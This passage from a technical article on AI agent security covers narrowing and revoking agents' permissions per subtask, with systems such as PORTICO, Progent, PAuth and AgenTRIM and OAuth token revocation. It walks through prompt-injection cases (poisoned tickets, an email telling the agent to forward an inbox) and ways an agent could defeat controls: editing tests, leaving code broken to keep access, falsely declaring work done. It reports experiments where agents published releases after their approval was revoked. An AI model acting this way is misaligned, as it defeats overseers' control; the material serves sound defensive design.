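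Some tasks can run in the safer order. The agent that has to migrate a customer database and answer public bug reports should finish the migration first, because the migration doesn't depend on the reports. In the repair task, the agent has to read the tickets before deploying, because they describe what to repair. But it can settle some decisions beforehand, such as which repository to change, which server to update and which managers receive the report.

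Plan-then-execute designs apply this idea to the whole task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a planner, usually a capable language model, that turns the user's request into a list of steps before the agent reads any outside text. A separate executor then carries out the steps in order and receives only the tool for the current one. In the paper's example, the plan is to calculate a total and then email it. The executor has no email tool during the calculation, so it cannot follow an injected instruction to send a message. The planner may need no tools, and a person or another program can check its plan before work begins.

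The planner should also compare routes, since some need fewer permissions than others. Zhou and Zhang propose looking first for a good enough plan that fits within the permissions already granted, and asking for more only if no such plan exists. By contrast, according to Parkinson and colleagues, systems usually check permissions when a tool runs, so the agent can't weigh them while it is choosing what to do.

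Narrow grants can work when an agent delegates its steps. *From Procedures to Permissions*, a 2026 paper on training agents to set permissions for their sub-agents, describes a task of deciding whether satellite images and survey records justify a boundary change. The main agent assigns the images, measurements and legal text to three sub-agents. For the images, an untrained model granted three tools and a whole folder, while the trained model granted one tool, the two images and a file describing them. The agent still completed the task. This is only one example, but it suggests that a subtask with a clear question can be done with very little access.

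A fixed plan controls which actions happen but not their content. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a company report online and emails a summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the website can't add a step to the plan, but can put a fraudulent link in the text that the agent summarises and sends. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly concludes, from a mathematical model of these designs, that an injection can't add a call but can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

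### Why agent tasks divide less cleanly

A server normally crosses its boundary once, but an agent discovers some of what it needs while doing the task. *ARGUS* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, calls such tasks "context-dependent". A planner can foresee that the repair will require editing code, but it can't name the file until someone has read the tickets.

Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising the work in stages. The agent first receives limited access for exploring, then uses what it learns to plan the work and request any further permissions. This resembles waiting for a server to finish start-up before analysing it, except that the agent may read hostile text while exploring, so the staging must limit what that text can influence. The agent can use a ticket to choose a file inside the repository that the user has already approved, but adding a second repository should require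 approval from someone entitled to give it.

Agents also return to earlier subtasks. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes some runs that move straight from exploring the code to locating the fault, repairing it and verifying the repair. In other runs, the agent switches between possible repairs, undoes and repeats its edits, or makes the right change and later undoes it. If the tests fail at step 14 of the repair task, the agent needs to edit the code again, but the monitor withdrew its permission to edit two steps earlier.

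SysComb removes a boundary if the permissions on both sides are the same. When permissions can only tighten, it also finds every group of phases that can lead back to one another and gives each group one combined filter. Grouping the repair task's phases this way would merge editing and testing into one ten-step subtask. The agent would then hold both permissions for all ten steps, which would raise exposure from 42 to 62 and give the agent write access to the code while it runs outside packages. The alternative is to keep the subtasks separate and grant edit permission again whenever a test fails, which requires a way to judge each new request.

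It can even be hard to tell that a subtask has ended. *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) divides a coding agent's work by its current hypothesis, a checkable guess about what caused the fault, where it is or what a repair must change. A phase starts when the agent adopts a hypothesis and ends when it adopts another or the run stops. It becomes clear only in retrospect whether the evidence supported the hypothesis or the agent merely abandoned it. This method works for labelling finished runs, but a monitor has to detect the boundary during the run, and it shouldn't rely on the agent to announce it when an attacker may have influenced the agent. Placing boundaries at observable results, such as a saved change or a passed test, is coarser but safer.

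### What the agent keeps after losing a permission

Suppose a ticket the agent reads at step 3 contains a hidden instruction. Withdrawing access to tickets after step 5 doesn't remove the instruction from the agent's context, which is everything the model reads before choosing its next action. The instruction is still there when the agent gets permission to edit code at step 6, deploy at step 16 and send email at step 18.

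Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, notes that when a system revokes a coding agent's permissions, a file's name may remain in the conversation even though the agent can no longer open the file. Zhou and Zhang note that information already stored needs separate controls on its use and release. Once the agent has sent that information to somebody else, changing the agent's permissions cannot bring it back.

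An attacker can exploit the delay by planting an instruction that the agent can't carry out until it receives a later permission. *ATBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents, includes scenarios with this kind of delay. An early episode places material in the conversation, and a later one tests whether the agent verifies it before acting on it. An agent could pass separate tests of each subtask and still fail a test of this kind.

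One remedy is to start each subtask with an empty context and give it only a checked result from the previous subtask. We can calculate the effect on the 20-step example by counting exposure from step 4, when the poisoned ticket first appears in the model's context.

| Arrangement | Exposure available to the poisoned ticket |
|---|---|
| All permissions held throughout, one shared context | 187 |
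| Each permission held only for its subtask, one shared context | 36 |
| Each permission held only for its subtask, fresh contexts | 4 |
| The same, but the poison passes into the editing subtask | 18 |

Dropping permissions reduces the exposure by 81%, but the ticket can still influence the use of all five permissions. With fresh contexts, it can influence only one, the permission to read other tickets during steps 4 and 5. Those figures hold only if the agent has no other route to the old text. If it saved its notes in a shared folder or a long-term memory, it may read them again in the next subtask, and *ARGUS* lists memory records and messages between agents among the known ways for an injection to enter.

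Tools can also return less data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats limiting the data given to the model as a separate level of least privilege, which may mean removing sensitive fields. If the help-desk tool leaves out customers' names and addresses, the agent cannot leak them when it later gains access to email.

### Passing on only a checked result

*AgentSys* (2026) tests this remedy with separate workers. Each worker processes a tool's output in its own context and produces a short value, which software checks for the expected form before it is returned to the main agent. With this isolation alone, attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time. With the full system, which adds other defences, 0.78% of attacks succeeded on one set of test tasks and 4.25% on another.

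A result can pass a format check and still be false, and the damage then depends on what the next subtask does with it. Suppose the ticket-reading subtask may return only a product name, a version number and a fault category from a fixed list. A poisoned ticket can't pass on a sentence telling the agent to delete a table, but it can cause the subtask to name the wrong product. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release outside the organisation. The source can answer only "yes" or "no", but a false "yes" sends out confidential material.

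Even an answer that looks harmless can leak information if the plan uses that answer to choose between actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* models an agent that labels data by its source and checks the labels before each call. If the labels track the data but not the choice of branch, a manipulated answer can make the agent take one branch when a private value is 1 and the other when it is 0. An attacker who observes the action learns the value, although the agent never sent it.

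Free text is harder still, because a useful bug report contains an error message and the steps that cause the fault, and no fixed list covers every case. A summary removes some of the attacker's wording, but the model that writes it has read the poisoned ticket. Zhou and Zhang also warn that a summary can mix facts with an approval and hide who gave it. For example, "The customer reports a crash, and the security team has cleared the fix" might come entirely from one ticket. Each claim in a summary should keep a link to its source, so that the monitor can disregard an approval that came from a customer.

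For a repair, the next subtask can check the reported fault by writing a test that should fail if the fault exists, running it on the unchanged code and rejecting the report if the test passes. This catches invented faults, but not harmful fixes suggested for real ones. The developer can leave suggested fixes out of the result, though the agent will then sometimes have to rediscover a good one.

The measurements in *AgentSys* don't show that losing context reduces performance, although that would seem likely, since a worker may discard a detail that matters three subtasks later. The agent completed 64.36% of tasks with the defence and 63.54% with no defence. The difference is too small to call an improvement, but it is evidence against a large loss in performance. According to the paper, long tool outputs and outdated observations make an agent's decisions worse, so removing them compensates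 for some of the lost context.

That result may not hold when a subtask's findings are hard to compress. In the satellite task, the main agent has to decide whether three reports agree. If the image analyst leaves out a faint track because it seemed unimportant, the main agent can't notice that the track matches an old survey line. It can ask the analyst a follow-up question, as long as the analyst still has its context and read permission. A developer who expects such questions can keep the analyst available with its narrow access and wait to grant any permission to change the official record until the main agent has finished comparing the reports.

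## Writing rules for granting and ending each permission

Once a developer has divided a task into subtasks, the monitor needs rules for when each permission starts and ends. PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents, has explicit rules for both. Santos-Grueiro built it to study lingering permissions, which still work after the subtask that justified them has ended.

### A contract for one small task

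In PORTICO's main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout, which limits how long a program waits for an answer. The agent must first change the project's API file, which handles requests from other programs, and then the serialization file, which converts data into a form that can be sent or stored. Before the agent starts, someone writes a task contract, and software translates it into four sets of rules.

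| Part of the contract | Content in the timeout task |
|---|---|
| Initial permissions | Read and edit the API file and its test; run that test |
| Grant rules | On request, read and edit the serialization file and read its test |
| Closing rules | End that grant when the tests pass, the subtask is complete or the current phase of work ends |
| Absolute prohibitions | Never read the packaging notes, change the list of required packages or contact any network address |

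The monitor also needs a catalogue that links each tool call to the resource it touches and its effect. This is hardest for the command line, where one tool can read a file, delete a folder or publish code. PORTICO identifies the files, network addresses and type of command in each line the agent submits. It refuses commands it can't classify or sends them to a person for approval.

### Request, grant, use and close

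The agent starts with only its initial permissions. It tries to read the packaging notes, which look relevant, but the monitor blocks it. It then requests the serialization file. A request can only select a rule that is already in the contract, so no argument could have gotten the agent access to the packaging notes. The monitor checks that the file, the operation and the current phase match the rule, then grants the permission.

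The grant gives the agent handles, which are references it can use but not forge. These appear in its list of options at the next step, and the agent must use one to open the file. The monitor records what each handle allows, tying it to one task, one resource, one kind of operation and one "epoch", the period between the start and end of the grant. PORTICO's file tools accept only handles, so the agent can't access a file just by knowing its name. Each grant takes the agent one extra turn.

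The agent now reads the serialization file through one handle and edits it through another. The monitor runs the tests. When they pass, it closes the grant before checking the agent's next call. The two handles disappear from the list of options, leaving the API file and its test. When the agent tries an old handle, the monitor refuses the call because the handle's epoch has ended.

The refusal provides the security. Removing the handle from the list only stops the model from planning around access it no longer has.

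### What closing guarantees

PORTICO's central property is that after a grant closes, no action backed only by that grant can run. In symbols:

for every step t ≥ c, a ∉ V(t)

Here V(t) is the set of permissions the agent can use at step t, and c is the first step after the monitor has processed the closing event. The pair a = (b, k) represents a permission together with the grant that supplied it. The operation is b, such as editing the serialization file, and k identifies the grant and its handle. If the monitor allows the same edit again, it creates a new pair (b, k′), and the old pair stays permanently invalid.

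The proof is by induction on the agent's steps. At the start, V contains only initial permissions. Before each later call, the monitor processes any closing events, deletes the closed grants, and rebuilds V from the initial permissions and the grants still live. A permission outside the initial set can enter V only through a new grant that matches a rule, so a closed grant cannot restore it.

This argument assumes that every tool call passes through the monitor and that the catalogue describes each call correctly. It also takes the contract as given. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately listed the packaging notes as something the agent could request, the monitor granted access to them. The property guarantees that permissions end when the contract requires, which is useful only if the contract specifies the right closing event.

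### Who may declare a subtask finished

PORTICO accepts a closing event from a test that the monitor launched, from the software that manages the workflow, or from a person who has logged in. Every grant also closes when the whole run ends. If the agent writes that the subtask is complete, the monitor logs the statement as text and does not change any grants.

If a permission ended only when the agent announced that it had finished, a manipulated agent could keep the permission by never announcing it. It could also announce too soon to get the permissions for the next subtask, because the end of one subtask often starts the next. For example, if an agent that repairs a software fault could report its own tests as passed, it could obtain the deployment key for untested code.

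It seems reasonable to let an agent give up a permission early, since this only reduces what it can do. A monitor could allow this without treating it as evidence that the subtask is finished. The remaining risk is that an injected instruction causes the agent to give up access it still needs, which would stop the work but wouldn't give the attacker any new access.

Tests are better evidence than the agent's word, but the agent can influence them too. In the timeout contract, it can edit the API test, so it could make that test pass by deleting the checks. The serialization test is a safer closing event because the agent can only read it. Even when the test file is protected, though, an agent can keep its access by leaving the code broken so that the tests keep failing.

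### Closing too early or too late

If a grant closes too early, the agent loses access it still needs. In one set of trials on real code repositories, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 cases when grants closed and in all 42 when they stayed open. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed too soon or provided no way to reauthorise the work, and to agents that didn't ask for a new grant. The paper recommends splitting the subtask or adding a trusted event that permits a new grant. Either option gives the agent much less access than leaving every permission open for the whole task.

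If a grant ends too late, the task still succeeds and nobody notices the leftover access. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that some coding agents in commercial or public use kept a user's approvals after the task that prompted them had ended. In simulated attacks, these old approvals raised the attackers' success rate by up to 35.1 percentage points.

Developers will hear about permissions that end too early but seldom about those that end too late, so they will tend to loosen the rules over time. When a permission ends should instead depend on how much damage it could do and how often the agent needs it again. Access to a deployment key should end immediately after use, even if the agent occasionally needs another approval. Permission to edit code on a test branch can last longer.

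In the 20-step repair task, ending the edit permission when the tests pass, instead of when the agent saves its change, keeps it active for three more steps at a weight of 2 and raises exposure from 42 to 48. The increase is small, and the agent can fix a failed test immediately, but it again has write access while outside packages run. The developer can reduce this risk by running the tests on a machine that doesn't hold the repository token.

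### When a later test fails

Even a sensible closing event can come too early. Suppose the serialization test passes and the monitor closes the grant, but a full test of the project later fails because the edit broke something else. In PORTICO, the agent can't reopen the old grant by explaining the problem. It needs a new grant based on a new trusted event, which the workflow software can supply by starting another editing phase whenever a full test fails. If the full test is quick, it is a better closing event than the serialization test.

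### Subtasks that run in parallel

Two sub-agents may need the same permission at the same time. If they share one grant, closing it when the first finishes cuts off the second, and keeping it open until the second finishes leaves the first with access it no longer needs. Giving each its own grant avoids both problems. In PORTICO's notation, the grants are two pairs, (b, k1) and (b, k2), which can be closed independently. PORTICO ties handles to a task, and its tests ran one request at a time, so a parallel version would also have to record which sub-agent owns each handle.

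Separate grants don't work for permissions with a total limit. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes that authority to two purchasing agents. Each stays within its limit of one, but together they buy two. The system can prevent this by reserving the single purchase for one agent before that agent starts, leaving none for the other.

Cancelling the parent task must also stop any work delegated from it. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that delegate work, arranges grants as a tree in which each child grant is narrower than its parent. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant below it. This matters when a sub-agent is waiting in a queue, because it may try to act after the main task has ended.

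### Subtasks that never finish

Some subtasks have no natural end, and others fail without producing the event that would end their permissions. Each permission therefore needs a limit that doesn't depend on the subtask succeeding. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents under restricted permissions, a permission can have an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. A limit on uses suits single actions such as sending a report, while a limit on steps or time suits open-ended work such as editing.

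Reaching the limit should end the permission without marking the subtask as complete. Otherwise, an agent could get the deployment key by waiting for its editing time to run out.

The following rules apply the same principles to the repair task. The limits are examples, and a developer would set the actual ones from records of earlier runs.

| Permission | Starts when | Ends when | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
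| Read tickets | The task starts | The monitor accepts a fault report in the required format | 8 steps |
| Edit code | The monitor accepts the fault report | The monitor's tests pass | 15 steps |
| Install and test | The agent saves a change | The monitor's tests pass | 10 steps |
| Deploy | The tests pass and a release manager approves | The server confirms the new version | 1 use |
| Send report | The server confirms the new version | The mail system accepts the message | 1 use |

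The contract should also forbid any change to the tests, because they end the agent's grant, or to the release script, because it runs after the agent's edit permission has ended.

### Writing the rules by hand

A person has to write a contract like this, which could take considerable effort for an agent that receives many different requests. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates covered all 70 tasks in the main collection, and that templates could reproduce 35 of 36 contract structures in tasks held back for checking. The study didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

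*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a study of task-specific permissions, also uses lists of allowed actions and resources that people have reviewed and the model can't change. This protects the rules from prompt injection, but not from mistakes made in writing them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies such mistakes as a weakness of systems that depend on complete, correct, hand-written rules.

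### Progent: a language model writes and updates the rules

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules from the user's request. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions. For example, a rule might let the agent send messages only to a named person. The monitor blocks any call that no rule allows, and the model can propose new rules as the agent learns more.

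In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. Alice wants a summary of recent emails posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding permission to read email and post to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that name. One of the emails the agent then reads contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would require another permission.

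Progent doesn't rely on the model to recognise the attack. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold at once, to compare the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. Writing A(P) for the set of calls that P allows, it applies the update automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update needs no approval if the old rules already allowed every call that the new rules allow. Any other update needs approval, even one that removes ten permissions and adds one. Only 6% of updates in the tests needed approval.

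The tests used AgentDojo, a standard set of office, travel and banking tasks with injected attacks, and the agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without a defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. The initial rules alone reduced this to 2.5%. Allowing updates and approving every one reduced it to 1.0%, and having a person review the rules reduced it to zero. The zero result assumes a careful reviewer who would refuse unlimited access to payments or a suspicious new recipient. People who see many approval prompts may be less careful.

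Generated rules also failed when an attacker's tool closely resembled a legitimate one. On a second benchmark, 3.9% of attacks succeeded against generated rules and none against hand-written ones, which could draw on the writers' knowledge of which tools to trust.

Progent's main weakness for dropping permissions is that it doesn't guarantee removals, although it does prevent unapproved additions. In the email example, the agent can still search and read email after finishing both steps. The model could propose removing those permissions, but Progent doesn't require it to when a step ends.

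### PAuth: the task authorises individual calls

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a method for web services that avoids granting a general permission to use a tool. The user signs the text of the task, and each service works out exactly which calls the task implies. Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance exceeds $1,000. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program, and ordinary software extracts the condition, the recipient and the formula for the amount.

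When Citi reports a balance of $1,200, it signs that value so the agent can't alter it. Chase checks the signature, confirms that the balance is above $1,000 and calculates a payment of $300. It then lets the agent pay $300 to the Citi account. If the agent tries to pay $301 or pay somebody else, Chase asks the user for explicit approval.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, based largely on AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks. PAuth held all 634 calls for approval. It let the agent complete all 100 tasks without extra approval when the instructions were precise, but only 71 with the original wording. One of the other 29 asked the agent to add a colleague to the "necessary" Slack channels without saying which ones. The agent can fill in such details and ask the user to sign the revised text, but the user then has to notice if a poisoned document supplied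 the wrong name or address.

The language model costs between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, and each service pays separately. A larger obstacle is that the services have to install PAuth or work through a trusted intermediary, and every service involved sees the text of the whole task.

Sharma and colleagues say PAuth leaves no permission in place after the task. This is true only if each service keeps sessions separate. Otherwise, an agent could repeat an approved call from another session. PAuth's rules also don't count uses, so the bank apparently has to prevent a second identical payment within the same task. The method suits payments and bookings better than the repair task, because nobody can work out the right code edit from the request in advance.

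### AgenTRIM: dangerous tools for one step at a time

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that needs no closing event. Before deployment, the system labels read-only tools as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. The agent keeps all low-risk tools throughout the task. When it proposes a high-risk call, it gets only the tools in that proposal, and only for that step. If it proposes a search and a payment together, the system allows the search and makes the payment wait.

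A second language model then evaluates each high-risk call. It receives only a short summary of the task's progress, which keeps the agent's reasoning from affecting the decision. But another language model writes that summary partly from tool results, so injected text could still affect the decision. The full system took about 1.85 times as long as an unprotected agent and cost about twice as much.

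The labels are also too simple for private data. An agent can keep reading customers' tickets after it has finished with them, because reading counts as low-risk by default. A developer can relabel the tool that reads tickets, but the agent would then need the judge's approval each time it opens one.

### Combining the methods

| System | Who or what sets the rules | What ends a permission | Main weakness |
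|---|---|---|---|
| PORTICO | A person, before the task | A closing event in the contract | The contract may be too narrow or too broad |
| Progent | A language model, from the request and tool results | A reduction the model may or may not propose | A reviewer may approve an attacker's addition |
| PAuth | A language model at each service, from the signed task | Nothing, because it approves exact calls | Vague tasks need more approvals, and services must change |
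| AgenTRIM | Risk labels and a judge at each step | The end of the step, for high-risk tools only | Labels or summaries may be wrong |

A developer can combine these methods by writing the prohibitions and closing events by hand for each kind of task and letting a language model fill in details such as the repository's name. Progent already supports part of this, since its generated rules can't override a hand-written prohibition. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) adds a restriction on where the details may come from. For example, a user's request can determine where a file is sent, but text from a retrieved document should not.

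The rules will still block some legitimate steps. *ToolFence* (2026), another permission system for agents, records a refused call as a proposal with its exact inputs. The software running the agent, or a separate language model acting as reviewer, can then approve a permission for that task, and the agent must repeat the call. The developer should also give each of these permissions a closing event and a limit, or exceptions will gradually build up because nobody remembers to remove them.

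## Withdrawing a permission so that it stops working everywhere

After a closing event, the monitor has to make the permission stop working. In the repair task, the agent finishes deploying at step 17. The monitor can then hide the release tool from the model, delete the deployment key from the agent's machine, and make the live servers refuse the key. Only the servers' refusal ends the permission.

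Hiding the tool leaves the key in place, and an agent that can run commands may be able to use the key without the tool. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the list of tools, which shows what an agent can call, from authorisation, which governs what it is allowed to do. Deleting the key fails if another copy exists, perhaps in a log file or with a sub-agent. Once the servers refuse the key, every copy is useless, including any the agent kept deliberately.

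The two weaker measures are still worth taking. Hiding the tool helps the model plan, and deleting the key makes theft less likely while the refusal is taking effect.

### Handles and brokers

A monitor can refuse access most easily when it controls the only way to reach a resource. PORTICO's handles rely on this. The monitor can cancel a handle without contacting an outside service, and a stolen handle doesn't work with other software. This approach works for files on a test machine, but a company's live servers usually accept a deployment key from whoever presents it.

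A credential broker, a program that holds the real credential and makes calls for the agent, gives outside services similar protection. Zhou and Zhang describe two examples. MiniScope passes on an agent's requests during one session without giving the agent a reusable credential. With SUDP, the user approves a standard description of one operation, and a custodian checks the approval and uses the secret to carry out the operation.

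An agent that never receives a secret can't leak it, and the broker can end the agent's access by declining its next request. But anyone who steals the broker's own credential can still reach the service, so that credential needs an expiry time and a way to revoke it.

### Tokens and how they end

Many outside services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without knowing the password. The program usually receives an access token, which it presents with each call, and often a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. How quickly an access token can be made to stop working depends on how the service checks it, and *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs.

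Some tokens are only references, and the service checks with the issuer at every call, so the issuer can revoke them almost immediately. Other tokens contain everything the service needs to authorize a call. This avoids a message to the issuer each time, but the service will keep accepting a revoked token unless the issuer has a separate way to notify it.

Short token lifetimes limit that problem. When the permission should end, the issuer stops renewing the token, and the service rejects it once it expires. The service doesn't need to receive a warning, so this works even if the monitor has crashed. The drawbacks are that the permission keeps working until the token expires and that a long subtask requires extra renewals.

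A revocation request can end a token before it expires, but the monitor has to revoke the right one. If it revokes only the access token, the agent may be able to get another with its refresh token. If it revokes only the refresh token, the current access token may keep working until it expires. The OAuth standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

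The server's success reply is also weak evidence that a token has stopped working. Lodderstedt and colleagues specify the same success code whether the server has revoked a valid token or received an invalid one, because an invalid token is already harmless. A monitor that sends a damaged copy of a token can therefore receive a success reply while the real token still works. Even after a correct request, the revocation may reach some servers later than others.

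*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for a security tool to request that an issuer revoke all of a user's tokens at once. This suits an emergency, but using it at the end of a subtask would also cut off the user's other programs.

Tokens can also have a limited number of uses. After 50 calls, for example, the agent has to request a new token, and the issuer refuses if the permission has ended. The main advantage over an expiry time is that the number of calls is capped however fast the agent works.

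None of these methods requires a new identity for each subtask. In July 2026, Microsoft advised companies to put time limits on an agent's roles, tokens and approvals while keeping its identity stable. The repair agent would keep one account with a minimal role, gain the deployment role at step 16 and lose it after step 17. Its logs would show one agent acting under different roles, and an administrator could stop it in an emergency by disabling one account. Microsoft also warns against sharing a secret among several agents, because this makes revocation slow and incomplete.

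### How many calls fit into the delay

Even a short delay can matter when software makes the calls. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares four ways of ending an agent's access by how many calls the agent can make after revocation. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, simulated an agent that makes 100 calls per time unit and whose access the issuer revokes at the start.

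| How access ends | Maximum calls after revocation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The token expires after 60 time units | Speed × lifetime | 100 × 60 = 6,000 |
| The agent checks for revocation every 23 units | Speed × (network delay + checking interval) | 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400 |
| The issuer sends a notice that takes 5 units to arrive | Speed × network delay | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| The token allows 50 uses | Number of uses | 50 |

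These figures follow from the formulas. The simulated agent always made 100 calls per unit, so all ten runs gave identical results. They show that the program applied the formulas correctly, but they aren't measurements of a real service. The figure for periodic checks is based on a network delay of 1 unit, while the figure for the notice is based on a delay of 5. Using 5 for both would raise the periodic-check figure from 2,400 to 2,800.

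The 6,000 calls are a worst case because the token was revoked at the start of its lifetime. If revocation is equally likely at any point in that lifetime, the average is 3,000 calls.

A use limit helps less when the agent is slow. At one call per time unit, the 60-unit token allows at most 60 calls, close to the 50-use limit. In another of Parakhin's simulations, ten slower agents averaged 32 unauthorised calls with 60-use tokens. They averaged 30 with expiring tokens, which happened to have 20 time units left, and 15 when the issuer sent notices.

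Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about 10 calls per second should not have time-limited credentials. It would be a mistake to drop the expiry time altogether, because a 50-use token that the agent has used only 10 times would keep its other 40 uses indefinitely. A token can have both limits, and the monitor can revoke it as well. For a speed v, lifetime L, notice delay d and use limit n, the maximum is then

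calls after revocation ≤ min(v × L, v × d, n)

With the figures above, this gives 50 for the fast agent, which the use limit stops, and 5 for an agent making one call per unit, which the notice stops. A language model choosing its actions one at a time is usually slow, but it can write a script that makes thousands of calls in a single step, so the monitor should plan for the script's speed.

Tokens with lower use limits must be renewed more often. Parakhin's formula gives an overhead of 2% with 50 uses per token and 10% with 10. The repair task's one-use deployment permission needs no renewal.

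A use limit caps the number of calls but not the damage they can do. Parakhin notes that an attacker could choose the most harmful calls within the limit, and deleting a customer table may take only one call.

### Work that continues without the token

Some work no longer needs the token that started it. At step 16, the release tool may have queued a job that a server will later run under its own account. The agent may have exchanged its key for a second token and given that token to a sub-agent. The agent may also have set up a trigger that starts a new job every night, so clearing the queue once isn't enough. A database may have prepared a change and be waiting for a final signal to commit it (make it permanent), which it will do without checking the original token again.

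In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) examine why the usual signs that an agent has stopped don't account for such work.

| Sign | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to cancel | Work already under way, or passed to another service, takes effect |
| The agent's process exits | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, queued jobs and triggers continue |
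| The issuer revokes a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Derived tokens, stored permission checks and accepted jobs still work |

Having all three signs isn't enough either. In their example, an agent reserves something with an outside service and puts a message in a queue. The controller receives a successful cancellation reply, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reserved action. The problem also occurs in existing agent software. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that actions can take effect after a framework reports that a run was cancelled.

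SpaceX's third Falcon 1 flight failed in 2008 because the first-stage engine kept pushing after the shutdown command. According to the company's account, reproduced in SpaceRef's *SpaceX Update* (2008), unburned fuel in the engine's cooling channels produced enough thrust to drive the discarded first stage into the second. A slightly longer wait before separation would have saved the mission. An agent should similarly wait for evidence that the old work can no longer take effect before starting anything that depends on it.

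Stages left in orbit can also explode, because they still contain propellant and pressurised gas. NASA therefore requires operators to remove the stored energy or reduce it to a safe level, for instance by venting the tanks. Hull and Schonberg explain in *Spacecraft Passivation* that operators first have to disable automatic recovery systems, which might otherwise counteract the shutdown. Similarly, automatic token renewal can undo the revocation of an agent's permission.

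### Refusing old work at the resource

Zhu and Wang propose tracing everything an agent does back to the approval that originally authorised it. Each approval has a number, and everything the agent starts under it records that number. To end the approval, the issuer first retires the number so nobody can use it to create new permissions. Each resource then installs a fence, a rule that rejects any further action under the retired number, whether it comes from the agent's own calls, a queued job or a derived token.

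The two steps were tested separately with a worker program that had already scheduled an action. The worker acknowledged a cancellation request and then tried to carry out the action anyway.

| Measures taken | Outcome of the scheduled action |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | Accepted in both runs |
| Cancellation and retiring the number | Accepted in the only run |
| Cancellation, retiring the number and a fence at the resource | Rejected in both runs |

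The fence also held in two other runs, one after a restart and one in which a program had loaded its records before the revocation. All these tests ran locally, with harmless records standing in for real actions. The results support the logic of the design, but don't show whether commercial services could provide such a fence.

A resource may have accepted some actions before its fence was in place. The fence can't undo them, so the resource has to issue a receipt for each one and confirm that it can't lead to further actions. For example, if the release went out just before the fence was in place, the record should show that the release happened and that the old key can't start another.

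Suppose a sub-agent monitors servers for two teams, and one team withdraws its approval. If the job needs both approvals, the sub-agent has to stop. If either approval is sufficient, it can continue under the other team's, but the system has to make that change explicitly and without expanding the job. Deleting everything connected to the first team would be simpler, but would also end work that the second team had legitimately approved.

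### Checking permission at the moment of the effect

A resource can check a permission and still act after the permission has ended. Suppose the release service checks the manager's approval and then spends ten seconds preparing the files. If the manager withdraws approval during that time, the earlier check no longer justifies the release.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes combining the permission check and the resulting change into one indivisible operation. A database can do this by locking the approval record while it makes the change. A withdrawal then either comes first and makes the operation fail, or comes after the change has already happened.

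Santos-Grueiro tested this with coding agents running on OpenHands, an open-source agent framework. The agents repaired a bug, tested the repair and published it to a code repository. After an agent read its approval to publish to production, the release service revoked the approval without telling it. When the service checked only whether the repository had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published without permission in all 12 of their runs. When the publishing operation also checked the approval, none of the 12 unauthorised releases went through.

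In 11 of the 12 protected runs, the agent then published to a staging area, which is used to test releases before they go live. It had separate permission to do so, and its instructions named staging as the fallback. Refusing an action therefore doesn't have to end the task if the developer has provided a permitted alternative.

Telling the agent about a revocation also helps, though it can't replace the check. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks with an unauthorised action when it received no notice of a change, and only one when it did. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 26 to 15. In 12 of those 15 cases, it had requested the final action together with the preparation, before the notice could arrive.

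When one service records approvals and another makes the change, a single lock can't cover both. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact action. The service making the change uses up the reservation in the same operation as the change.

The reservation can stay valid after a withdrawal until it expires, which brings back a small delay. If its lifetime is τ and each service's clock is within ε of the correct time, the action can happen no later than τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. For example, a five-second reservation with clocks accurate to a tenth of a second can last up to 5.2 seconds. If that is too long, the two services need a way to cancel reservations or to commit the action together.

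In these tests, the extra checking in Santos-Grueiro's system added less than a millisecond on average, compared with a simpler direct check, to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

### Deciding whether anything remains

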